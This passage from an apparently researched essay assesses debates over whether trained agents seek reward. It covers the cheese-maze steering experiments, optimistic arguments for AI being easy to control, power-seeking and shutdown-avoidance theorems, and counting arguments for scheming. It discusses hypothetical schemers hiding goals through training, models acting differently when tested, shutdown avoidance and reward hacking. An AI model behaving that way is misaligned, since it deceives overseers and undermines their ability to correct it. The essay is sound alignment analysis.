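Next, they set a single number in channel 55 to a high value, as if the cheese were at the corresponding spot. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well when the target was far from the mouse's usual route to the corner. In mazes of 13×13 squares, the average probability per step of following the direct path to a chosen square was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all eleven. At the higher rate, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move about 2.6% of the time, though it could still recover from a wrong move and arrive. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

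The best-known intervention was the *cheese vector*. For a maze $m$ with cheese at $c$, the researchers recorded the activations $A$ with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and took the difference:

$$v = A(m, c, \text{start}) - A(m, \varnothing, \text{start})$$

They then subtracted $v$ from the network's activations at every later step. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding $v$ had almost no effect. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Turner also made a "top-right vector", which drew the mouse further into the corner, and found that he could combine it with $v$.

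The team described these edits as changes to the mouse's goals. A commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might just record where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation consists of simple computations that don't look like motivation individually, and that changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location counts as redirecting its pursuit of cheese. Turner's definition is reasonable, but the commenter's reading fits the results better. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location, which would explain why adding the vector does nothing and why subtracting it works only for cheese in nearly the same place. Hiding the cheese would stop the mouse from pursuing it without changing the mouse's goal.

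### How the public predictions fared

Before publishing these results, Turner invited readers to forecast them. His post *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, written under the name TurnTrout, listed dozens of questions about the mouse's behaviour and the network's internals. Only a handful of people answered in public, and some of them skipped questions.

| Question | Probabilities readers gave | What the team found |
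|---|---|---|
| Does the network plan for a single goal? | 0.5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 80% | No, in the team's judgement |
| Does cheese close to the corner attract the mouse more? | 90% | Yes |
| Does straight-line distance from the decision square matter? | 70% | Probably, but weakly |
| Can editing at most 0.1% of activations send the mouse to a range of places? | 10%, 20%, 20%, 60%, 62% | Often, but not everywhere |

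Most readers correctly doubted that there would be a single goal. It is harder to judge which of the other two options was right, "several contextually activated goals" or "something else weirder". The team favoured several goals, but also wrote that the mouse's goals were richer than getting cheese and going to the corner. Two readers had given the weirder option probabilities of 70% and 99%.

The worst predictions came from readers who underestimated how easy the editing would be, though the team didn't measure success by the thresholds in its own questions. One reader was 75% confident that nobody would get the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes even a third of the time. Turner's rough guess afterwards was 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. He had promised to publish the team's own forecasts, but nobody seems to have scored the whole set.

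Turner said he wouldn't have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory, which counts in the theory's favour as a source of ideas. But correctly predicting that the mouse would head for the top right and turn aside for nearby cheese is weak evidence for the theory, because one reader did so by reasoning only from how image-processing networks work.

### From cheese to language models

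In the March write-up, the team conjectured that the same trick might change the values of much larger models. Turner gave this a 60% chance for language models early in the project, lowered it to 35% when other vectors failed on the mouse, and then raised it to 65%. The method, *activation addition*, appeared in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). It runs a model on two contrasting prompts, such as a kind one and an unkind one, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds a multiple of the difference while the model writes. Nina Rimsky, Turner and others applied a version of it to the model Llama 2 in 2024, and researchers were still developing variants in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026). Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* explains that adding a vector works when a concept lies along a straight line in the model's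 activations, but not every concept does. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead. Steering is useful whether or not shard theory is true, because a language model can have a direction for kindness without having learned kindness from reward.

### Could the mouse have wanted reward?

Nothing in the maze study suggests that the mouse pursued reward as something separate from cheese, but this network could hardly have done so. Its only input was a picture of the maze, which didn't show the reward. It had no memory from one step to the next, and each episode ended when the mouse reached the cheese, so it never saw anything after a reward. Like the CoinRun agent, it had an output that estimated future reward, but the part that chose its moves didn't receive that estimate. Reward also never came without cheese, so nobody could give the mouse the choice that Turner had used to define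 a reward optimizer.

Christiano would presumably have made the same forecast about this mouse as Turner. They disagreed about systems that understand where their rewards come from, and a network whose only input is an image of the maze can't help settle that disagreement.

The study is better evidence against the idea that training turns a network into a maximizer of a single goal. But it examines only one small network in detail, and the team chose that network for its conflicting behaviour. A mixture of goals is also not necessarily reassuring. Langosco and colleagues thought goal misgeneralization might be more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to pursue the wrong goal. Testing Turner's prediction required systems that already have a concept of reward and can sometimes get it without doing the task. Researchers later ran such tests on language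 models.

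## 2023: from a claim about reward to a case for optimism

Yudkowsky told the podcast Bankless in early 2023 that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope, who put the risk at about 5%, answered the interview point by point that March in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. By December he and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, had started the website AI Optimists, where they estimated the risk of extinction at 1%.

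Turner did not argue in July 2022 that AI was safe, and Pope wrote that August that inner alignment might well be hard. Some of Pope's 2023 arguments depend on the group's claims about reward, but others would work just as well if every trained agent wanted only reward.

### Smiley faces and text prediction

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognize human happiness, then rewarding more powerful machines whenever people were happy. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the universe with molecular smiley faces. Pope replied that realistic agents "don't simply seek to maximize their reward function's output", and that the machine's values would depend on which of its thoughts the rewards reinforced.

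This reply depends on Turner's prediction, or at least on a weaker version in which reward-seeking is not the default. The reply removes one reason to expect disaster without giving a reason to expect success, and Pope himself doubted that Hibbard's plan would work.

Pope also extended the claim from reward to text prediction, the objective language models train on. Yudkowsky had made what he called a "wild guess" that a model trained to predict people might come to like tiny pseudo-people who are easier to predict. Pope answered that training a network on an objective "almost never" gives it the goal of maximizing that objective. He compared this to water, which runs downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower, and to the human brain, which learns to predict what it will see next without making people sit in dark rooms to make prediction easier. He added that when a prompt tells a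 language model that it can influence its future training data, the model chooses whatever texts suit the role in the prompt, not simply the most predictable ones.

"Almost never" is a stronger claim than Turner's. The water example supports only the definitional point that a process can minimize something without wanting to. Pope later conceded that he had overclaimed about people, who may learn to dislike unpredictable surroundings. The behaviour of language models is better evidence because the prompt lets them pursue the supposed goal, though a model playing a role may not reveal any preferences of its own. Pope's reply also only partly addresses Yudkowsky's guess, because a taste for pseudo-people need not involve wanting to predict well. It would be a by-product of training on prediction, much like the accidental goals Yudkowsky had described in *AGI Ruin*.

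### Ice cream and the levels of learning

Yudkowsky used ice cream to illustrate how goals go wrong in a new environment. Evolution shaped people to want honey and cooked gazelle, and then they invented a food with more sugar, salt and fat than anything their ancestors ate. Pope retold the story in terms of reinforcement, as he and Turner had done with the baby and the juice. Eating ice cream triggers inborn reward circuits, which makes people more inclined to eat it again. His advice to developers was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions", which he said isn't easy because they often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

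Pope's account relies on the reinforcement claim and doesn't need the prediction. It explains why people go back for more ice cream better than it explains why they first try it. A person can want a dessert after reading the menu, and a pretrained model could likewise choose an action it has encountered only in text. His advice also fails when a bad action looks good to the people giving the rewards, which was Wentworth's worry about fake diamonds.

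Pope then returned to his 2022 case against comparing AI training with evolution and added a new argument. He divided every learning process into three levels:

| Level | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Neural activity | Activations |

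Evolution acts almost entirely on the top level, since each newborn has to learn everything again. The move from the ancestral to the modern environment is therefore more like training a fresh system on different data than like putting a trained system in new situations. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more in their behavior than one system does when tested on both kinds of data, so Pope thought the usual analogy made AI look more unpredictable than it is.

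This argument is independent of the 2022 claim, and it weakens Turner's use of evolution as an example. If we can learn "roughly nothing" about alignment in machine learning from evolution, as Pope wrote, then evolution is also poor evidence that training on reward won't produce reward-seekers. It can still serve as a counterexample to a universal rule, and Turner used it for little more than that.

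Rejecting the analogy was not enough to support optimism, so Pope also repeated his earlier point that gradient descent, unlike evolution, "directly optimizes over values / cognition". This point reflects the group's view that reward shapes an agent's thinking, and Pope now treated that shaping as a source of control.

### The sharp left turn

In April, Pope applied the same reasoning to the *sharp left turn*, a hypothetical point when an AI's abilities suddenly improve in many areas while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this often point out that humans went from stone tools to rockets in very little evolutionary time.

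Pope explained the human case with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, he wrote, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans began to pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does. AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then delete the result, so he saw no comparable gain to be had from preserving lost learning.

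Pope concluded that nobody should cite evolution when forecasting the pace of AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* calls this "quite a leap", because the same standard would rule out most arguments from historical precedent. A commenter pointed out that humanity made another jump when it took up farming, long after culture began, so the start of cultural transmission can't be the whole explanation. Pope's calculation is a good reason not to expect the same jump from the same cause, but it doesn't rule out AI speeding up in other ways. He named two himself, AIs that do AI research and AIs that seek out their own training data.

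None of this depends on what reward does, and Pope's claim that alignment would survive such a jump depends on it only partly. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent technical advances, and expected no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairs. This is a judgement about engineering, which he urged researchers to test. He thought AIs that refine their own training data were riskier, because they might drift from human-compatible values. But he considered the risk manageable, because the "first-order effect" of training a model to do something in one situation is to make similar actions more likely in similar situations. He admitted that second-order effects may be harder to predict.

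The CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin in new levels, shows that this first-order rule guarantees little. A developer who knew the rule would still have had to find out whether the network had learned to seek the coin or the end of the level.

### Is anyone looking for the flaws?

Yudkowsky often compares alignment to computer security, where a defence that stops 99% of attacks soon stops almost none because the attackers adapt. Pope replied that an alignment method that works 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because there is usually no intelligent adversary trying to defeat it. For example, ChatGPT doesn't try to trick itself into breaking its developer's rules, although users try to trick it. He also argued that an AI doesn't need to resist every possible manipulation if it wants to avoid being manipulated, much as decent people try to avoid situations where they would act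 badly.

Pope presented this as a point about research methods, but it depends heavily on the 2022 prediction. A model whose goal is reward has a reason to look for mistakes in the reward function, which makes it the adversary that Pope said was missing. A scheming model would also have a reason to look for weaknesses in its overseers' methods. Pope granted that a bad enough failure would create an adversary, but said that this possibility doesn't make present research adversarial. That is true of research on models that neither seek reward nor scheme, but the argument can't also be used to show that training won't produce models that do.

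### From shaping cognition to good values

In *AI is easy to control*, the main essay on their website, Belrose and Pope compared training an AI with raising a child. Steven Byrnes's reply of December 2023, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes the comparison at length. If parents could observe and modify everything in a child's brain, they could calculate which changes to its synapses would produce the behaviour they wanted. They have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still turn out reasonably kind. AI developers can read and adjust every weight, and Belrose and Pope wrote that "when it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system."

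Their reasoning, so far as it comes from the 2022 argument, runs as follows:

1. Reward shapes a network's cognition and doesn't simply become its goal.
2. Developers control the rewards, the data and the updates.
3. Developers can therefore give a network good values.

The conclusion also requires that developers can predict which cognition a given set of rewards and data will produce, or at least detect the wrong cognition in time to correct it. Turner's essay supports only the first step, which doesn't show that the resulting cognition is predictable.

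Suppose a model chooses between an approved answer, which earns a reward of 1, and another answer, which earns 0. Under the rule from the trash robot example, the average update to the score of the approved answer is $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives it. The update is 0.25 when the model gives that answer half the time, about 0.01 when it does so 99% of the time, and zero when it always does. At that point, neither an honest model nor one that only wants approval changes any further. The developers still control every reward, but these rewards no longer help them tell the two models apart.

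*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* makes this objection more generally, arguing that a smart AI could perform well under many different reward functions while having any of a wide range of goals. Belrose and Pope had argued that gradient descent would remove a secret plan to kill people, because training could turn the circuits behind the plan into circuits that improve performance. This is plausible if the plan contributes nothing to performance. But in Cotra's story the model performs well *because* it has a hidden goal and wants to get through training, so removing its reason to behave well could lower its reward.

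Byrnes pointed out that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose asked why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire. Byrnes allowed that the brain's way of updating desires is probably much cruder than gradient descent, so his example doesn't refute the claim about neural networks. But it makes the slogan less comforting, since an innate reward system apparently leaves much of a person's mind unaltered.

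### Evidence from language models

The optimists supported the missing premise mainly by pointing to how language models behave. In *My Objections*, Pope wrote that how well developers can instil a behaviour depends roughly on how much data demonstrates it. Yudkowsky had set the task of making an AI copy a strawberry cell by cell without destroying the world. Pope replied that there are no examples of people copying strawberries, but a great many of people acting on human values. He also expected different training runs to produce similar minds, because developers use similar methods and mostly train on human text. He cited a study in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers.

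These points make language models look more predictable than a random sample of possible minds. But even if each of the forty numbers could take only two values, there would be about a trillion combinations. And a network that classifies images well doesn't show which goals a network will acquire. The point about data is stronger, but it mostly concerns imitation. A model that learned decent behaviour from human text would be evidence for optimism whether or not reward tends to become a goal.

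*AI is easy to control* also argued that developers can manage without perfect predictions, because they can reset an AI's memory and test it in many simulated situations, which nobody can do with a child. Byrnes objected that some future AIs will keep learning as they work, as people do, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Belrose answered that developers could include this learning in their tests. That would help with gradual change, but a model that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them is a harder case. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, didn't think the optimists understood networks' learning tendencies well enough to rule out such a model.

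In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares argued that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". He thought researchers could probably close this gap eventually, but that others might build dangerous systems first. He compared well-behaved language models to squirrels that reproduce successfully. The fact that squirrels haven't invented birth control, he argued, tells us little about what they would do if they were much smarter.

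Pope wrote in a comment on *Quick takes* that Soares had misunderstood the point about access to the weights, which was that an optimizer with access to a system's internals can control it better than one without, even if the person using the optimizer has no idea how the system works. Pope was right that a developer can change a model's behaviour without understanding it. Byrnes agreed about the access but noted that it might take decades to explain intuitively why a model wrote "apple" and not "banana". To know what a network will do in situations unlike any in its training, a developer needs either that kind of explanation or tests that cover those situations, and gradient descent alone provides neither.

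Yudkowsky corrected a misreading of what he had said about Go programs, in a comment that Pope quotes, but he didn't reply to *My Objections* point by point. He had meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it, and Pope had thought he was talking about training. Pope added a long answer, but neither the misreading nor the correction concerned what reward does to a network.

### Less control, not more

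The pessimists' main reply is that if reward doesn't fix an agent's goal, choosing the reward gives developers less control over that goal than they would otherwise have. *Some quick thoughts* describes two tasks: specifying a safe target, then finding an AI that pursues that target rather than something that merely coincided with it in training. Mikulik had drawn the same worrying conclusion in *Utility ≠ Reward* four years earlier. An AI that reliably maximized its reward would be dangerous, but its developers would know its goal.

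An example with invented numbers shows how much the optimism depends on the missing premise. Suppose a powerful AI that mainly seeks reward has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, one with other goals has a 40% chance, and the two kinds are equally likely. The total risk is then 60%. If Turner is right and the chance of a reward-seeker is only 5%, the risk falls to 42%. The chance of catastrophe from an AI with other goals would have to be about 1% for the total to reach Pope's 5%. Most of the reduction therefore has to come from confidence about those other goals.

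One reason for the optimists' confidence was that most people come to care about others, even though each person's reward circuits are fairly simple. Byrnes thought the optimists gave too much credit to upbringing and too little to evolved social drives, which nobody yet knows how to write down. He also denied that training on human feedback reproduces those drives, because it approximates the preferences of adults instead. A reward based on adult preferences might still produce a kind AI, but the evidence for that has to come from AI systems rather than from children.

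Byrnes had two further objections. The first was that *AI is easy to control* treats the properties of current language models as evidence about all future AI. He thought the essay wouldn't apply to later systems if they plan and keep learning as the brain does. Belrose denied this and said the arguments hold as long as developers use optimizers with access to the system's internals. Byrnes's second objection applies even if she is right. Developers might know an easy way to build controllable AI and not use it, since some people will want machines that pursue their aims relentlessly. He thought a takeover would still be likely in that case. Belrose replied that the 1% estimate excluded misuse and that well-behaved AIs would probably contain the others.

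Marks was also very optimistic about language models not much smarter than the smartest people, but he worried about systems far beyond that. He considered this his biggest disagreement with the optimists. Belrose and Pope expected each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next. Another commenter replied that this would work only if each generation were aligned in a strong sense. If developers merely prevent an AI from doing damage while they use its work, the commenter argued, its successor could still be waiting for tasks too hard for people to check.

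### How much of the optimism came from the reward argument?

For Pope the connection is direct. In *My Objections*, he described his approach as shard theory, restated the group's view of reward in his reply about smiley faces, and thanked Turner for comments. One reason not to make too much of the connection is that he also thanked Byrnes, who shared the group's view that agents needn't pursue reward but remained far more pessimistic than Pope.

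The arguments seem to have spread. Pope's April essay won first prize in an AI contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, although that essay relies least on the claim about reward. Another optimistic essay, *Why we mostly don’t need to worry about AI*, took up the idea of an innate reward system, and a reader replied that he was "pretty confused" by almost everything in it on the subject. After *My Objections* appeared, one reader was surprised that someone who had read it still treated 10% as the lowest reasonable estimate of the risk.

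Few people left a clear record of what changed their minds. One LessWrong user credited Turner with the observation that fairly simple reward circuits lead people to develop complicated values, and took this as evidence that a reward function needn't be very precise. That observation comes from the 2022 work, but more from its account of human values than from its claim about what agents want. A member of the optimists' chat group, whose estimate had fallen from about 10% to below 5%, argued instead that AIs of roughly human ability could do a huge amount of safety research in a few months. A year later, the same person had become slightly more optimistic about the technical problem because models had improved without showing very dangerous capabilities.

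Pope himself relied heavily on the success of training on human feedback. He has argued that each of OpenAI's assistants up to GPT-4 was more robustly aligned than the one before, which could reassure someone who didn't know Turner's argument. Later optimists could also argue from other premises. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lacks evidence for the claim in its title. This objection would be just as strong if trained agents did turn out to want reward.

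## 2024: the charge that many risk arguments rest on reward maximization

In March 2024 Turner published an essay, originally a memo for a retreat, claiming that many arguments for existential risk from AI are wrong. Activists and researchers were asking the US government for new AI laws, and he thought some of their proposals relied on "erroneous or unsound arguments". He mainly criticized two ideas: that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek reward, and that training will probably produce schemers because so many possible goals would lead a model to scheme.

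Turner had become more optimistic because he had stopped believing certain arguments for danger. He said he wasn't making a positive case that alignment is easy. He claimed that developers wouldn't get a schemer merely by pretraining larger language models and adding light training on human feedback. This claim didn't cover AIs that developers deliberately train to act autonomously.

### The case against Bostrom

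Turner began with Bostrom's view in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning is an unpromising approach because it tends to produce reward maximizers that eventually wirehead. Turner called this "nonsense". He repeated that reward only controls how strongly training adjusts the network, and said there was no known case of reinforcement learning producing an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. He guessed that the idea began with control theorists in the 1950s, who reasonably spoke of minimizing cost, and that reinforcement learning researchers then spoke of maximizing reward, a phrase Bostrom repeated.

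Turner added that Bostrom's practical forecast was backwards, because training on human feedback had become the best available tool for aligning language models. This point is weaker than the first, because Bostrom was predicting what would happen to much more intelligent systems, and mostly had in mind agents that learn values and plan. A later reviewer of Turner's essay wrote that people had always expected reinforcement learning to be useful while systems were too weak to fail catastrophically. The lack of known reward-seekers is also only weak evidence, since Turner cited no search for them among systems that understood where their rewards came from.

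Turner said the mistake had wasted tens of thousands of hours of the field's research time, including thousands of his own. He suspected that it had also shaped safety techniques such as debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and said that such techniques rest on the assumption that an AI is motivated by its training signal. One researcher replied that debate is an attempt to specify a reward that is harder to exploit. Such a reward would be useful even if reward only shapes the model, because rewarding a misleading argument strengthens whatever in the model produced it.

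Turner again blamed the word "reward" for misleading people, and he complained that "reward hacking" covers two different things. In a well-known OpenAI experiment, an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Its training had directly reinforced the circling. Training may never have reinforced an AI for deciding by itself to edit its reward counter, so the boat experiment is poor evidence that AIs will do this.

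### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner spent the thousands of hours he regretted on theorems about power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and "most" is defined over the different ways of rearranging those numbers among the states. If one choice leads to more options than another, at least as many of the rearranged functions favour the first as favour the second.

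Suppose the trash robot has finished its shift. It can let its owner switch it off, or it can go into a hallway that leads to three rooms and stay in one of them forever. It gets no reward in the hallway. Being off and being in each room give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step, in some order, so there are 24 ways to assign them. Being off gets the highest reward in six of these. In the other 18, a robot with a discount factor above 0.75 does best by not letting its owner switch it off.

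The paper defines the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

where $V^*_R$ is the highest return available from $s$ under the reward function $R$, and the average is over the reward functions that the agent might have. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as the discount factor approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 0.5. The hallway has a power of 0.75, because that is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

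The theorem describes what an optimal policy for each reward function would do, not what training produces. Applying it to a trained robot requires assuming that training gets close to an optimal policy and that the policy would keep optimizing the same reward function in new situations. Turner once thought the danger followed fairly directly. In 2021 he told the podcast AXRP that an AI choosing among outcomes would pick a non-catastrophic one under only a very small set of objectives. Even then, he doubted that maximizing an objective was a good way to describe the AI people should want.

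Turner and Prasad Tadepalli weakened the first assumption in 2022. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* points out that trained agents need not be "even approximately reward-optimal", and extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. The result depends on the process being *retargetable*, meaning that changing some parameter, such as the agent's goal, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Turner thought this version might apply to real agents. By 2024 he was more critical, and joked that he was an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them.

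### Shutdown avoidance without reward maximization

A year before Turner's essay, two DeepMind researchers, Krakovna and Kramar (2023), tried to connect the theorems to training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They accept, citing Turner, that an agent may not learn to optimize its training reward. They assume only that it learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, for example, it includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

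The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. By assumption, none of the states it could reach from there appeared in training. Changing the rewards of those states therefore doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training data.

Take a goal in the set that favours shutting down, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state that the agent could keep returning to. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the other repeatedly. Its discounted number of visits to that state is

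$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1}\,\mathbf{1}[s_t = s_{\text{rec}}]\right]$$

where $s_{\text{rec}}$ is the state it returns to. If $V$ is above 1, the swapped goal favours staying on. An agent that reaches the state on its second step and every second step after that has a $V$ of about 4.7 when $\gamma = 0.9$, but only 0.67 when $\gamma = 0.5$, so the argument requires an agent that cares enough about the future. If there are $n$ suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ different counterparts that don't. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when $n$ is nine.

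This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the fear of shutdown avoidance depends on agents wanting reward. But it assumes instead that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list this among their simplifications, along with nonnegative rewards and the complete break between old and new states. A random pick treats the reward of every unseen state as unrelated to anything the agent has learned. Real networks carry features over from training, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running to the end of new levels. Shutdown avoidance could be much more or less likely than the count suggests, depending on which features carry over.

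The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar point against the original theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that they don't show that AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent could keep its options open in order to save whales. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If someone objects that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown loses its force too.

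His last objection is about where values come from. A person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of the person's values would favour a crime, but the person isn't decent by luck, because upbringing doesn't shuffle values at random. Thorstad notes that the 2021 model includes neither value learning nor a training environment, and he is right that the theorems can't supply a probability without them. He is less convincing when he says that a superintelligent agent would need only imperfect moral learning to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. Such an agent would surely understand the moral reasons, but the theorems don't settle whether training would make it care about them.

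### Counting schemers

The second half of Turner's charge concerned an argument in AI risk researcher Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer can have almost any long-range goal, because earning reward now helps it survive training and pursue that goal later. Schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the possible high-reward models, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

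Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume that models value reward for its own sake, since a schemer wants reward only as a means to another goal. Turner's 2022 claim even slightly supports the argument, because if reward automatically became a model's goal, there would be no wide variety of goals to count. Turner therefore needed a separate objection, which he took from a draft by Belrose and Pope, who had published their criticism of counting arguments in February 2024.

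Belrose and Pope showed that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions give the right answer to all 992 problems. Almost all of these functions are wrong on nearly every other problem, since a function chosen at random has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any given new sum right. Yet the trained network did well on new problems. Training evidently isn't a random draw from the functions that fit the data, and Turner concluded that the counting argument provides roughly no evidence of scheming.

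Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid, but said he had always been counting something else. One candidate was the possible settings of a network's parameters. Many settings can compute the same function, so a function that more settings compute takes up a larger share of the total. Turner replied that nobody understands these shares well enough to say whether schemers have the larger one, and that Hubinger had admitted this. One of Hubinger's co-authors on *Risks from Learned Optimization* supported Hubinger's account, saying he didn't remember ever seriously considering a count of functions.

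Carlsmith welcomed the criticism and said it would be very good news if the arguments for scheming were all bogus. He granted that his own version was not rigorous, but he didn't think Belrose and Pope had shown schemers to be improbable. Suppose all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. We could reasonably guess that he had Chinese food. Then we learn that the city also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and that Bob went golfing last week. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but that gives us little reason to be confident that he avoided the Chinese restaurants.

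Evidence that Bob actively prefers Mexican food would be different. Likewise, Carlsmith wanted to know why training favours generalization and whether the same cause disfavours schemers. If networks generalize because training favours simple functions, it might also favour a schemer with a simple goal. A schemer also doesn't obviously overfit, since it pursues the same goal during training and afterwards. He added that Belrose and Pope hadn't addressed two arguments in his report that take into account the path training takes. In one, which resembles the second half of Cotra's argument, a model acquires a goal that merely accompanied reward and later begins to scheme to advance that goal.

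The addition example shows that an outcome isn't necessarily probable just because more functions produce it, but Carlsmith's reply shows that little follows from this about schemers. Turner wrote that without the counting argument the probability of scheming "plummets substantially". How far it falls depends on what else a person believes. If someone thinks scheming is 50% likely and the counting argument had tripled the odds, dropping the argument lowers the probability to 25%. If it had raised the odds by only a fifth, the probability falls to about 45%. Several commenters asked where Turner's low starting estimate came from, which the essay doesn't explain. One of them accepted that larger models with light training probably wouldn't scheme, but put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%.

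Turner nonetheless concluded that if developers needn't expect scheming, they can rely more on experiments, and it becomes "far easier to just use the AIs as tools". He still wanted developers to test for scheming, and he supported rules that would take effect if anyone observed an AI seeking power autonomously. He also worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, competition to automate economic decisions, misuse by governments, and power concentrating in opaque automated systems and in the hands of their owners.

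### Does failing to converge make an AI safe?

The later reviewer who had defended Bostrom's forecast also had a more general objection to Turner's use of the claim about reward. If a design would be dangerous when learning worked perfectly and the agent maximized its reward, Turner can reply that deep learning doesn't reliably reach that optimum. The reviewer granted this, but thought it very unlikely that falling short would make the agent safe while leaving it highly capable. Counting on that would be like hoping that a rocket will reach the moon *because* the engineers' equations leave out some errors.

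Someone answered that two alignment failures can sometimes cancel. A reward function might give its maximum to an agent that wireheads by hacking its own memory, which is a failure of outer alignment. Turner and Byrnes had argued that an agent might protect its values by refusing to wirehead. That refusal is strictly a failure of inner alignment, but it cancels the first failure.

The reviewer replied that avoiding one specific disaster does nothing to bring about the specific good outcome people want, just as a rocket that misses the moon because of faulty navigation doesn't land on Mars. The reviewer also thought the errors would tend to make matters worse. If training favours simple goals, it would favour "make these bits of the input high" over anything resembling human preferences, because that goal is much simpler.

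This is a strong objection to treating the gap between reward and goal as a source of safety. It has less force against Turner's narrower claim that Bostrom's argument gives no reason to expect wireheading specifically. The rocket comparison also assumes that only reward aims the agent. The concepts of honesty and harm that a language model gets from pretraining might make a good outcome more likely than a random miss would, but this does not follow from the claim that reward is not the goal.

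### The training Turner left out

Another objection was that the essay had excluded the most important case. A commenter described AIs that reason at length and are rewarded for results over very long training on varied tasks, until they learn to pursue outcomes in many kinds of circumstances. Many people who worried about scheming expected powerful systems to come from training like this. Turner agreed that such training could be "a very bad idea". "You train for agency, you might well get agency", he wrote, though he didn't think disaster would obviously follow.

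In the same discussion, someone else predicted that imitating human text would remain the most efficient way for AIs to gain new abilities until they were close to human level. If so, developers would need little reinforcement learning before AIs could do much of the safety research themselves. Others already doubted that companies were using so little reinforcement learning, since they were probably rewarding GPT-4 and Claude 3 for writing code that worked.

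Developers have since moved closer to the case that Turner set aside. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method for its model R1, in which much of the reward came from automatic checks on mathematical answers and code. Developers have extended this kind of training to agents that use tools over many steps. Training still includes human feedback and imitation, but the essay's description of pretraining followed by light adjustment no longer fits the leading systems.

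The change matters for Turner's own account of reward, in which a person who thinks about reward before each bite of pizza gradually comes to seek reward. A model that reasons before it acts can write a similar thought, such as a guess about what the automatic tests will check. If the guess helps the model pass the tests, the training update makes that kind of reasoning more likely.

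## 2024 to 2026: do trained language models seek reward?

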